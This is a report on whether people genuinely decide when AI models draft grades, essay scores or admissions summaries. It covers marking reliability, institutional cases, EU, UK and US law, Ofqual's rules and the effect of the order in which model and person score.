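# Human decisions on AI-drafted assessments in admissions and grading

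## Decisions about students and the place of a person in them

AI-assisted assessment uses machine-learning models, today mostly large language models, to score student work, propose grades or sort applications. A growing number of schools, universities and exam boards use or test such models, and most of them say that a person makes the decision. Typically the model produces a drafted assessment, which gives proposed scores or findings on one case, with reasons, and a member of staff accepts or changes it. Whether that person really decides depends on what they see, in what order, how much time they have, and what happens if they do nothing. Public statements usually leave out these details.

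This report covers six kinds of decision. Admissions offices offer or refuse places. Placement decisions put students into a course or level, such as remedial or standard mathematics. Committees award scholarships. Teachers and examiners give marks that count towards a qualification. Departments decide on progression, which is whether a student moves up a year, repeats it or leaves. Panels decide whether a student has committed misconduct, such as handing in someone else's essay.

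Summative assessment produces marks that count towards a grade, a qualification or progression. Formative assessment gives students feedback while they still have time to improve. The same software can serve both. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 19 teachers in Washington State could either let students see the AI's comments and resubmit or allow them a single attempt. If a comment on a draft is wrong, the student can ask the teacher about it the next day. Jisc, a British body that supports colleges and universities with digital technology, piloted AI marking tools with 38 institutions and found formative work to be the most effective and low-risk use, according to FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach*.

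A wrong summative decision is harder to take back, and a small difference can have large consequences. Tes, a British magazine for teachers, gives the example of a student whose college place depends on whether they get a 3 or a 4 in GCSE English, an exam pupils in England take at about 16. Some pupils also get a 4 when they arguably earned a 3. Few of them will complain, so appeals mostly reveal errors that hurt the student. The penalty for misconduct can be worse than a lower grade. In Tes' *Ofqual* (2026), Sir Ian Bauckham, head of England's exams regulator, Ofqual, warns that students who use AI in coursework without disclosing it could lose the whole qualification.

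Exam boards correct marking mistakes, within limits. After the summer 2025 exams, they found marking errors in 198,880 of the 513,045 components (such as one paper out of two) they reviewed, or 38.8%, according to Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?*. These were challenged papers rather than a random sample, so the error rate across all papers may differ. Boards should also not replace one legitimate mark with another, as Ofqual (2019) explained, so a pupil whose examiner was severe but within reason keeps the severe mark. An applicant to a selective university often has even less recourse, since the university may give no reasons and may have filled the place by the time anyone reviews the decision.

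### From submission to result

An application to a large American university includes a transcript, essays, letters of recommendation and activities, and staff first have to turn the transcript into data. A model can do this *extracting*. *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025) described a tool at Georgia Tech that spares staff from typing each course on a transfer student's transcript into a database. The University of Pennsylvania calls its own uses of AI, which include interpreting transcripts and grading scales, "administrative rather than evaluative", and its staff review the results before they affect a file. But a wrong conversion can still affect evaluation, because it changes the grades that every later reader sees.

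AI can also summarise applications. Syracuse University's model puts grades on a uniform scale, gathers information on the applicant's high school and drafts a short summary for the file, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions*. Stony Brook University has tested using AI to summarise essays and letters and point out details such as an illness or a death in the family. If the summary omits an illness, a hurried reader won't know to look for it.

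Some programs do the *scoring*. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill used one to rate the writing in applicants' essays, and Virginia Tech's essay reader supplies one of the two scores on each short essay. A model can also do the *ranking* and *recommending*. Lowry writes in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of AI and Admissions* that many current tools sort candidates into "accept" and "reject" piles, and that many law schools already put applicants into presumptive admit and deny piles, largely on their credentials. Sorting applicants this way is a form of recommendation. Recommendations can also help students. Georgia Tech has tested a tool that identifies low-income students who qualify for federal Pell Grants and may not know it.

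The last step is *notifying* the applicant. The decision takes effect on the applicant at this point, though the step looks like clerical work. If software sends letters based on a status field, then whoever or whatever filled in that field made the decision.

A pupil in England writes her exam answers by hand, and the exam board scans them. A model that marks text needs a transcription first. Williamson warns in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, that handwriting recognition built on language models can be biased towards common words and "correct" apparent errors. This is a problem in an exam that tests spelling. For most on-screen marking, the board splits the script into questions and distributes them separately, so several people may contribute to one grade without any of them seeing the whole script.

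At the scoring stage a model could propose a mark, though Ofqual's rules don't allow it to be the sole marker. It could also just flag unusual answers, or recommend a second look when its own mark is far from the examiner's. It would rarely be used to summarise. The board then adds up the marks, turns the total into a grade and issues results in August.

### Three arrangements with one name

People use "human in the loop" for at least three different arrangements.

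| Arrangement | What the person does | What it means for one student |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding each case | Looks at every student's work and settles the result | Someone considered this student |
| Checking a sample | Re-marks or reviews some of the model's results | Someone may have considered this student |
| Watching statistics | Follows averages, spreads and error rates | Nobody considered this student |

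If a model scores 20,000 essays and staff check 5% of them, 19,000 students get a score that no person has looked at. If staff watch only the average score, they won't notice when the model gives 300 students two marks too few and another 300 two marks too many, because the average stays the same.

In the strict sense, a human in the loop is a person who must act before a model's output takes effect on someone. This requirement is met for every student only when someone decides each case. Deciding each case also allows for a named decision-maker, who has the authority to decide the case and answers for the decision. Sampling and statistics are still useful because they can reveal patterns that no one would notice from single cases, such as harsher marks for one group of students. Williamson asks how far expert psychometricians' monitoring of statistics would count as human review of automated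 marking, and leaves the question open. It's hard to see how it could count as review for a student whose script nobody opened.

### Rubrics and disagreement between markers

Markers judge work against a rubric, a written set of criteria with marks attached, which British exam boards call a mark scheme. Williamson distinguishes three designs. An objective scheme gives one correct answer, and the marker checks for a match. Under a points-based scheme, the marker looks for particular elements and awards a point for each. A levels-based scheme describes several levels of performance. The marker picks the description that fits best, then chooses a mark within that level's range. Some levels-based schemes do this separately for each aspect of the work, and others use a single overall description for each level.

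Expert judgement enters these designs at different points. For a one-word answer such as "oxygen", examiners do most of the thinking beforehand, when they decide which misspellings to accept and whether to allow the chemical symbol. For a long essay, they do much of it while marking. Admissions readers may have even less fixed guidance. The director of undergraduate admissions at the University of Michigan's business school says the school reads essays to learn about the applicant rather than grading them as assignments.

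A clear rubric helps both people and models. Participants in the Jisc pilots found that the tools gave more accurate and consistent results when staff had written down their expectations at the start. But a model may not follow even a clear rubric. Teachers in the study by Tian and colleagues reported that the tool scored some students out of 20 on a ten-point assessment and took off points for things that weren't in the rubric. They found its written comments more useful than its scores.

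Trained examiners disagree too, and exam boards measure how much. Senior examiners agree on a "definitive" mark for a response, and the board includes that response in other examiners' work without identifying it. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed about 16.4 million marking events from 2017, nearly all of this type. They estimated that a student's chance of receiving the definitive grade was 0.96 in one mathematics qualification and 0.52 in an English language and literature qualification. The chance of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 0.95 in every qualification.

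The interpretation of these numbers is disputed. HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, published by a higher-education think tank, concludes from the same study that about a quarter of all grades are wrong. Rhead and colleagues describe the comparison with a single definitive mark as relatively stringent, since some answers have more than one legitimate mark, and Ofqual maintains that marking is "generally good" and comparable with marking in other countries. "Wrong" seems too strong a word for a mark that a competent examiner could defend. But the student gets only one grade, which might have been different with another examiner.

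Essays often have no true mark to test a model against, so testers usually measure its agreement with human markers instead. A common measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the gaps between two markers' scores with the gaps expected by chance.

To calculate it, take the difference between the two marks on each piece of work, square it, and average the results. Call this $D_o$, the observed disagreement. Then pair every mark from one marker with every mark from the other, regardless of whose work it was for, and average those squared differences as well. Call this $D_e$, the disagreement expected by chance. Then

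$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose that three markers score the same ten essays from 1 to 4:

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Marker B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Marker C | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

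A and B agree on seven essays and differ by one mark on three, so $D_o$ = 3/10 = 0.3. Pairing each of A's marks with each of B's gives 100 pairs whose squared differences add up to 210, so $D_e$ = 210/100 = 2.1. Kappa is 1 − 0.3/2.1, or about 0.86.

A and C agree on nine of the ten essays but are three marks apart on essay 2, so $D_o$ = 9/10 = 0.9. C gave the same set of marks as B in a different order, so $D_e$ stays at 2.1 and kappa drops to about 0.57. Simple percentage agreement would have ranked C above B.

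Kappa is still an average, so one large disagreement lowers it noticeably in a batch of ten essays but hardly changes it in a batch of ten thousand. A high kappa also doesn't show that the marks are right. Williamson reports that research and industry guidance treat agreement with human marks as insufficient evidence on its own. One reason is that disagreements between two people tend to reflect their individual quirks, while a model may also differ from people systematically. For example, it may penalize weak spelling more heavily, which would repeatedly disadvantage the same kind of student.

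### Why institutions use models, and what could go wrong

The obvious motive for using AI is the volume of work. Ofqual reports that students in England produced more than 17 million exam scripts in summer 2025, and that exam boards filled around 73,000 examiner contracts to mark them. Virginia Tech received 57,622 applications for 7,000 places and was notifying students later and later. It expected to send decisions a month sooner with its AI essay reader.

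The case on cost is less clear. According to Higher Ed Dive's *3 admissions experts on why they require — or nixed — supplemental essays*, the University of Michigan spends $500,000 a year on 125 to 150 part-time readers for over 115,000 applications. That is a little over four dollars an application, not counting permanent staff's time. According to Edexec's *Yorkshire School Trials AI to Mark Exams Amid Workload and Cost Concerns*, a school that tried AI on mock exams paid about 45p for each long answer, and its teachers' workload went up for the time being because they kept marking alongside the system.

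Virginia Tech's head of enrolment made the case for consistency to Gecker, saying that people get tired and models don't. Examiners disagree enough that this argument deserves to be taken seriously. It holds best for older scoring engines, which always give the same answer the same mark. Generative models may not, and Williamson cites research that found their outputs varied even on settings meant to prevent this. A consistent score can also lose its value. CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications, admissions offices scramble* (2026) reports that UNC-Chapel Hill stopped rating essays automatically, and that a spokesperson blamed the spread of AI writing tools among applicants. The University of California and USC use only human readers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews* (2026).

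The main worry is that the person only signs off on the AI's draft. Syracuse's dean of admissions says that "AI does not admit or deny any student," and UNC promises on its website that trained people evaluate every application comprehensively. An office could make the same statements whether its staff read each file closely or clicked through a queue of drafts. Williamson draws on a legal argument that the AI is still the decision-maker when a person approves its output without challenging it. That seems right as a description of who made the decision, though how the law classifies such a case is a separate matter.

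Efficiency makes this hard to avoid. An institution saves no time if reviewing a drafted assessment takes as long as marking from scratch, but if a reviewer spends only a tenth of that time, it's unclear how much they could have checked. People may also be worse at checking work than at doing it, Williamson notes, particularly when most of it is correct, and a mark already on the screen can pull their own mark towards it, an effect known as anchoring. The Jisc pilots also found that keeping a human in the loop "can be hard to maintain in practice".

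Anyone who builds a system that drafts assessments has to settle three design questions. The first is whether readers score an essay before they see the model's score, since a reader who sees that score first may only be reacting to a number. The second is what the system may do without a person, since reminding an applicant about a missing letter is very different from turning her down. The third is what the system records. If the log holds only a final mark and a staff member's name, nobody can tell afterwards whether that person weighed the case or just approved the draft.

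## What the law counts as a human decision

Two EU laws apply to an AI-drafted assessment. The 2024 AI Act covers the software and places duties on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the decision about the student. A university can comply with one law and breach the other, because the AI Act's duties depend on what the system is for, while the GDPR's rule on automated decisions depends on how the decision was made.

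The UK, California and Colorado have their own legal tests for what counts as a human decision. England's exams regulator has a rule on marking, and the companies that sell language models add conditions in their usage policies.

### The education entries in the AI Act

Most of what the AI Act demands of schools and universities concerns "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that put a system in this class, and point 3 of the list has four entries for education:

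- (a) determining access or admission, or assigning people to institutions and programmes
- (b) evaluating learning outcomes
- (c) assessing the level of education that a person will receive or can access
- (d) monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

Lawmakers singled out these uses, without banning them, because they can shape a person's education and career, and so their ability to earn a living.

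The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, give examples for each entry. No final version existed on 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) had reported that the Commission planned to adopt one by the end of the year. The examples may still change, and the final guidelines won't bind the EU's Court of Justice.

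| Decision | Entry | Example in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | 3(a) | A system that reviews applications, transcripts and test scores to determine eligibility |
| Scholarship | 3(a) | A system that determines eligibility from income, expenses and family size |
| Placement | 3(c) | A test that recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class |
| Marks | 3(b) | A tool that analyses tests and proposes grades that count towards a final evaluation |
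| Progression | 3(c) | A system that assesses whether a student is ready for the next stage |
| Misconduct | 3(d) | A system that watches for cheating during an exam |

The entry on misconduct covers only the monitoring of tests, so it excludes software that checks homework or essays for plagiarism after the student has handed them in. This exclusion is hard to justify by the size of the risk, because a student can lose a qualification over coursework as well as over an exam, and an essay checker can also be wrong.

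In classifying assessment tools, the European Commission separates summative from formative assessment. Tutoring software that gives feedback is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if it also produces end-of-unit reports that the teacher uses to set grades. A tool for intermediate marks that count towards the final mark is also high-risk. The classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, but Legal 500 points out that a restriction in the terms of use doesn't keep a product out of the high-risk category if its marketing promotes high-risk uses.

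The duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027. Lawmakers postponed them from August 2026 through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and many national authorities were behind schedule. As of October 2026, only one of the expected standards, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date. The new date doesn't depend on the standards, so institutions shouldn't count on another delay.

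If a provider puts a system on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once someone significantly changes its design. Systems for public authorities, which may include many state schools and universities, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. It's unclear whether replacing a grading tool's underlying language model counts as a significant change in design. If it does, few tools whose providers replace the model every few months will stay exempt for long.

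### Why a reviewer does not change the class

According to the European Commission, a provider can't avoid the high-risk class by having a teacher approve every grade. Human involvement can't change what a system is for, so it has no effect on whether the system falls under Annex III. The grading tool in the table only proposes grades, and staff in the placement examples may accept or override each recommendation, but these systems are still high-risk.

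An admissions system is also high-risk if its evaluation could influence the outcome. Virginia Tech's AI essay reader, which supplies one of two scores, would very probably count as high-risk if a European university used it.

This reading seems right because human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems. If a provider could take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a reviewer, the rules requiring that reviewer to be competent and able to override the system would no longer apply. The provider could then add an "approve" button and avoid any check on whether the person clicking it reviews anything.

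The person's role can still help to show that the system does only a limited job, such as preparing a file for someone who then makes the whole assessment.

### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that does one of four limited jobs, on the idea that such a system doesn't materially influence the decision. Providers assess this themselves, but they must document the assessment before they put the system on the market, and they must also register the system. The European Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

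Under point (a), a system may perform a *narrow procedural task*. It may sort applications by level, such as undergraduate or graduate, or flag duplicates and incomplete forms. It may also calculate averages from marks and weights that people have already settled. For example, if a student gets 60 on an essay worth 40% of the course and 70 on an exam worth 60%, the system may calculate the overall mark of 66. The exemption does not apply if the system makes a value judgement, such as by scoring or ranking applicants, or by labelling documents "useful" and "less useful".

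Point (b) covers systems that *improve the result of a completed human activity*. For example, a teacher writes an exam, and software points out ambiguous questions or inconsistencies with the rubric. The teacher decides what to change, and the exam's difficulty doesn't change. Software that reviews a teacher's marks and offers substantially different ones goes beyond improvement.

One of the examples under point (b) looks doubtful. During an online test, a human invigilator suspects a student of copying and uses an AI system to check. The system, trained on known cases of cheating, analyses keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that the behaviour is consistent with cheating. A suspicion is hardly a completed assessment, and the system's output could well determine what happens next. A provider would be unwise to rely on this example when designing a product before the final guidelines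 appear.

Point (c) allows a system to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. If an instructor who usually gives high grades for an assignment gives one group low grades for similar work, the software may flag the change, but only after the instructor has finished grading. It must also explain the discrepancy, so that a person can review it together with the evidence behind the original grades. It can't change a grade by itself, or infer criteria from old decisions and use them to propose a new assessment. A model that marks every script and flags large differences from the examiner's mark probably wouldn't qualify, because it makes its own assessment.

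*Preparatory tasks* come under point (d). A system may index, search and translate the documents in an application and extract data from them. It may also suggest questions for a teacher to ask when assessing whether a student is ready for a course. It loses the exemption if it produces a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case.

AI summaries of applications are harder to classify. The draft contains no example of a model that condenses an essay for an admissions reader, as Syracuse's model does for its applicant files. Choosing which three facts from a 650-word essay the reader will see involves a judgement about the applicant, unlike moving a date of birth into a database field. It resembles labelling documents as useful or less useful, so a cautious provider would treat such summaries as high-risk.

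Providers can't avoid high-risk classification by splitting a system up. The European Commission treats components that together materially influence a decision as one system, including when they are AI agents working together. A transcript reader that would be exempt by itself becomes part of a high-risk system if it feeds grades into a model that ranks applicants.

### Why profiling removes the exemption

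An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even when it does only one of the four limited jobs. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance, reliability, interests or behaviour. Profiling rules out an exemption because the exemptions are for systems that leave the judging to people, and evaluating a person is already part of that judging.

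This will apply to many education tools. The European Commission expects systems under point 3 to often evaluate personal aspects, in particular to analyse or predict how a student's studies will go. It even counts a system as profiling if it assigns children to schools by home address, siblings and parental status. But merely classifying people by age or sex isn't necessarily profiling, because it may not involve any prediction or conclusion about them. It's not obvious why sorting children by school catchment area counts as profiling when sorting people by age may not.

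Profiling staff also removes the exemption. In an example from recruitment, a system that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A tool that flags odd grading patterns would presumably lose it too if the school also used the tool to rate its teachers.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text that the European Commission publishes, the system must enable the people who oversee it to:

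- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely

For an essay-marking tool, this could mean telling teachers that the model is unreliable on very short answers, letting them change any mark, and giving the head of department a way to halt the marking. A provider that offered only an "approve" button would not give teachers the power to override. The requirement on automation bias is much weaker, because people can be well aware that they tend to trust a machine too much and still do it.

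Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A teaching assistant who knows the subject but can't change a mark lacks authority, while a dean who can change any mark may lack competence if they have never taught the subject. The Act doesn't say what support includes, but a reviewer given 30 seconds per essay seems unlikely to have enough.

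Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, tell students that the institution is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match a system's risk, autonomy and context, but it does not require a person to decide every case. The Act requires two people to confirm each result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. A university that checks a sample of AI grades could therefore argue that it complies with Article 14, though it would have more trouble with the GDPR.

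### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent. Each exception comes with safeguards, and the rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health information.

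In guidelines adopted in 2018, EU data-protection authorities give university admission as an example of a decision significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the guidelines, a decision is still "solely automated" if staff routinely apply the system's output without any real influence on the result. Human review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

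The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score and got only a general explanation of the method. SCHUFA argued that it merely produced scores and that its customers made the decisions.

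The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The referring German court had found that banks refused almost all consumer loan applications when the score was low. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant would then be unable to get an explanation from SCHUFA, which had not formally decided anything, or from the bank, which didn't know how the score worked.

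Admissions is a close parallel. Suppose a company scores applications for a university, and the university rejects 990 of the 1,000 applicants who score below a certain level. Under the Court's reasoning, the score is probably the decision, even though an admissions officer signed the 990 rejection letters. If the university instead rejects 700 of the 1,000 after reading each file, this is much less clear, because the Court didn't say how strong the reliance on a score must be.

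The ruling may also apply less directly to a university that runs its own model. SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, which created the gap in protection. A university that both scores and decides holds all the information, so the student knows whom to ask. But keeping the model in-house does little for a university if its staff follow the scores almost without exception, because their involvement is still only token.

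Article 22 may change. The Commission proposed new wording for it in November 2025 as part of a wider simplification of EU digital law. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, has agreed on its position on the data-protection part of the package.

### Tests in the UK, California and Colorado

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling. The Act doesn't define the term further, but ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

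The new test comes with looser rules, under which UK organisations may generally make significant decisions without a person if they provide safeguards, including a way to obtain human intervention. The strict limits remain for sensitive data, such as an applicant's account of a serious illness in an admissions essay. A university that lets a model reject applicants based on their essays could therefore easily be subject to those limits.

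California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more precisely. Its rules on automated decision-making apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

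A reader who sees only the model's score and summary would fail this test if the essay itself is relevant, as it nearly always is. The rules cover admission, the award of degrees and certificates, suspension, and expulsion. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. However, the rules apply only to for-profit businesses above a certain size, which excludes the public and non-profit institutions where most American students apply.

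Colorado's AI Act of 2024 uses a different test from California's. It defines a high-risk system as one that makes a consequential decision, or is a "substantial factor" in making it, in areas that include education. A factor is substantial if an AI system generates it, it assists in making the decision and it could alter the outcome. Almost every AI-drafted assessment fits that description, however carefully someone reviews it, so a Colorado college could not have avoided the law by adding a human reviewer. Legislators postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, and the Act's future has remained in dispute, so a college should check which rules currently apply to it.

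### Ofqual's rule that a marker is a person

In September 2023, Ofqual told all exam boards in England that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its regulations. Its policy paper gives two reasons (Ofqual, 2024). The regulations require human judgement in marking decisions, and AI marking could be biased, inaccurate or opaque, which would be unacceptable when so much depends on the result. In December 2023, Ofqual also told exam boards that using AI as the only remote invigilator was unlikely to comply with its regulations.

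The requirement of human judgement comes from the General Conditions, the rules that exam boards must follow, which define an assessor as a person who marks work or reviews the marking. Marking involves using a set of criteria to judge the level of attainment a learner has shown. Under this definition, a board can't appoint a model as the assessor, however accurate it is.

Some automatic marking is still allowed. Ofqual doesn't count a computer applying a fixed marking key as AI, because human experts have decided in advance what earns a mark and the program can't go beyond that. Ofqual also sees opportunities for AI to complement human marking and check its quality.

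It's less clear whether a board can claim to have two markers when a model proposes each mark and an examiner approves it. The definition requires the person to judge the work against the criteria, and someone who accepts a proposed mark without reading the answer hasn't done that. On this reading, the AI would be the sole marker in that case. Ofqual has not specified how much of the work the person must do.

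Ofqual replaced the policy paper on 16 July 2026. The new version's aims are to enable safe AI-driven innovation and growth, keep regulation proportionate and transparent, and continue managing risks to qualifications. Its introduction mentions efficiency and productivity, which the 2024 introduction didn't. The new version is friendlier to AI in tone, but it doesn't change the definition of an assessor. Ofqual would have to change or reinterpret the General Conditions to allow a model to mark alone.

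### Conditions set by the AI developers

An institution that builds its system on a commercial model also has to follow the developer's usage policy. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. It names education as one of these areas but doesn't define human review.

Anthropic's policy of September 2025 is more specific about the reviewer and narrower in scope. For high-risk uses, a qualified professional in the field must review the output before it becomes final, and the customer must disclose the use of AI. These uses include standardised tests for school admission, including the scoring or ranking of prospective students, and language and professional certification exams. The policy's list doesn't mention ordinary course marks. The requirements apply only to consumer-facing uses, so it is unclear whether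 they cover a university that uses the model internally and sends students only the final result.

These are terms of a contract between the developer and its customer. The developer can cut off a customer that breaks them, but it could rarely tell whether the professional read the essay.

### What the tests share and where they differ

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires of the person |
|---|---|---|
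| EU AI Act | The system's purpose is on the high-risk list | Competence, training, authority and support; the ability to override |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision is solely automated | To avoid this: authority and competence to change the decision; consideration of all relevant data |
| UK Act of 2025 | A significant decision lacks meaningful human involvement | To avoid this: involvement that is "meaningful", in light of the extent of profiling |
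| California's rules | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | To avoid this: understanding and analysis of the output and other relevant information; authority to change the decision |
| Ofqual's rule | An exam board marks students' work | Judgement of the work against the criteria |

For a decision to count as human, the person usually must have the authority to change the result, the competence to judge it, and access to the evidence, which means the student's work as well as the model's account of it. They must also consider that evidence. California's rules spell out all four requirements. The AI Act is explicit about authority and competence, but much less clear about whether the overseer has to look at any particular student's work.

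The laws differ most in what real human review changes for the institution. Under Article 22 of the GDPR and the UK and Californian rules, a decision with real human involvement falls outside the rules on automated decisions. Under the EU AI Act, human involvement doesn't change the system's risk class, and the provider and deployer keep all their duties. A European university whose staff read every application carefully and use a model's ranking as one input may therefore make no automated decision under the GDPR but still be running a high-risk system under the AI Act.

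A university can show that a reviewer has authority with a job description, and competence with qualifications and training records. Consideration is much harder to prove, especially from a log that holds only a name and a final mark. None of these rules settles whether reviewers must form their own view of the work before they see the model's score.

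## The order in which model and person judge

A model and a person can assess the same piece of work in three orders. The model can draft an assessment for the person to review. Both can score the work in parallel, without using each other's scores. Or the person can record a score first and then see the model's. Even with the same model and staff, the order affects how independent the person's judgement is, how long it takes, and what happens when the two disagree.

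Williamson compares several such arrangements for exam marking in her working paper for Ofqual. Where AI generates the marks and people review all of them, she expects no gain in efficiency and a risk that reviewers will anchor on the AI's marks or accept them uncritically. Where AI marks alongside an examiner and an answer is flagged for review if the two marks differ widely, she notes that this avoids anchoring and helps the exam board monitor its markers. She presents these as initial observations and doesn't test them, but both follow fairly directly from what the person can see and has to do in each arrangement.

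Checking only a sample of the AI's marks would save more time, but it's hard to know what to do when a checker finds a bad mark. If nobody can explain it, people may have to re-mark every answer. If someone can, the board could re-mark only the affected answers, but it would then judge those students by slightly different criteria from everyone else. Williamson also considers letting the model mark most answers and sending only flagged ones to people, an option covered in the next section.

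### The model drafts and a person reviews

When the model judges first, the reviewer sees the student's work next to the model's proposed score, often with reasons. The reviewer accepts or changes the score, then confirms it as final. In the simplest version, a reviewer who disagrees replaces the model's score with their own, and no further steps follow.

Williamson suggests that a second marker should look at the work when the reviewer disagrees with the AI. This protects students from a careless override, but it also makes changing a draft more work than approving it, which gives a reviewer with many cases left an incentive to approve. An institution could reduce this incentive by also sending a random share of the approved drafts to a second marker.

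To compare what the orders cost in time, suppose that it takes two minutes to read and score a short essay. The hours of human work for 1,000 essays would then look roughly like this:

| Arrangement | Hours |
|---|---|
| One person scores each essay | 33 |
| Two people score each essay | 67 |
| Model drafts, person reads in full | 33 |
| Model drafts, person spends 20 seconds on each | 6 |
| Model and person score in parallel, second person reads 10% | 37 |
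| Person scores, then sees the model's score and takes 15% longer | 38 |

The 10% is an illustration, while the 15% is close to what a hiring trial found. A model saves time if it replaces a second human reader or if the one remaining person reads less. An institution that already uses a single marker can save time only if that marker reads less, which also makes the human decision doubtful.

Anchoring can be hard to detect afterwards. An examiner who would have given an essay 11 out of 20 might see a proposed 14, think it a little generous and settle on 13. The log would show an override, which looks like independent scrutiny, but the model's proposal would have raised her mark by two. A later section describes experiments on how well reviewers catch wrong drafts, including one with Greek teachers.

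The AI's draft can be a summary instead of a score. At Syracuse University, AI conducts "the first review" of transcripts and drafts a summary, and staff decide afterwards, according to Higher Ed Dive. At North Carolina State University, AI summarises key data from the application and transcript before a person reads the essay and reviews the whole application, according to ABC11's *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges*. A summary has no number to influence the reader's judgement, but it can still shape what they look for. Reading the essay before the summary would be an easy way to guard against this.

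### UNC-Chapel Hill's writing score

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill used a model's score in this way for several years, according to The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025). From 2019, UNC sent application essays, without identifying information, to Measurement Incorporated, whose scoring engine, Project Essay Grade, rated the writing from 1 to 4. UNC had trained the engine on scores from its strongest evaluators and run two pilot studies.

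Admissions readers then considered the score along with the rest of the application and could override it. UNC didn't use the score to remove applicants in a first round. Rachelle Feldman, its vice provost for enrolment, said she didn't think a decision would ever be "yes or no based on that score alone".

Her office wanted readers to concentrate on what applicants wrote and spend less time on grammar. This splits the criteria between model and person. Williamson considers the same idea for exams and warns that a student could get credit twice for one quality. At UNC, a fluent essay could get a 4 from the engine and then impress a reader who was supposed to be judging the content.

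A more serious weakness is that the readers apparently didn't score the writing themselves, so there was nothing to compare the engine's score with. An essay that deserved a 3 and got a 2 would keep the 2 unless a reader noticed. Feldman said the engine was generally more consistent than human graders, which is plausible, but if it's consistently wrong about one kind of essay, occasional overrides will correct only a few of the errors.

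The service was cheap, at no more than $53,000 for the 2024–25 cycle, but applicants and parents objected when the student newspaper reported on it. UNC's media office responded that there was "no legal obligation to require and/or read essays", according to EdScoop's *UNC uses AI to auto-score enrollment application essays*.

### Both score in parallel

Under parallel marking, the person sees the work and the rubric but not the model's score. The system then compares the two scores. If they are far apart, another person reads the work. If they are close, a rule determines the result and nobody looks at the case again.

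Under the simplest rule, the person's score stands and the model only checks it. Williamson cites a 2012 framework that includes two older alternatives. One is to add or average the two scores, and averaging turns an 8 from the examiner and a 10 from the model into a 9. The other is a composite score, which treats the examiner's mark as one more measured feature of the essay and gives it a weight. With a weight of 0.3 for the examiner and 0.7 for the model, the same essay gets 9.4.

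Averages and composites can reduce random error, but they give the student a score that no person chose. Williamson considers it essential to establish who is accountable for the final mark. This is much easier if the examiner's own mark stands.

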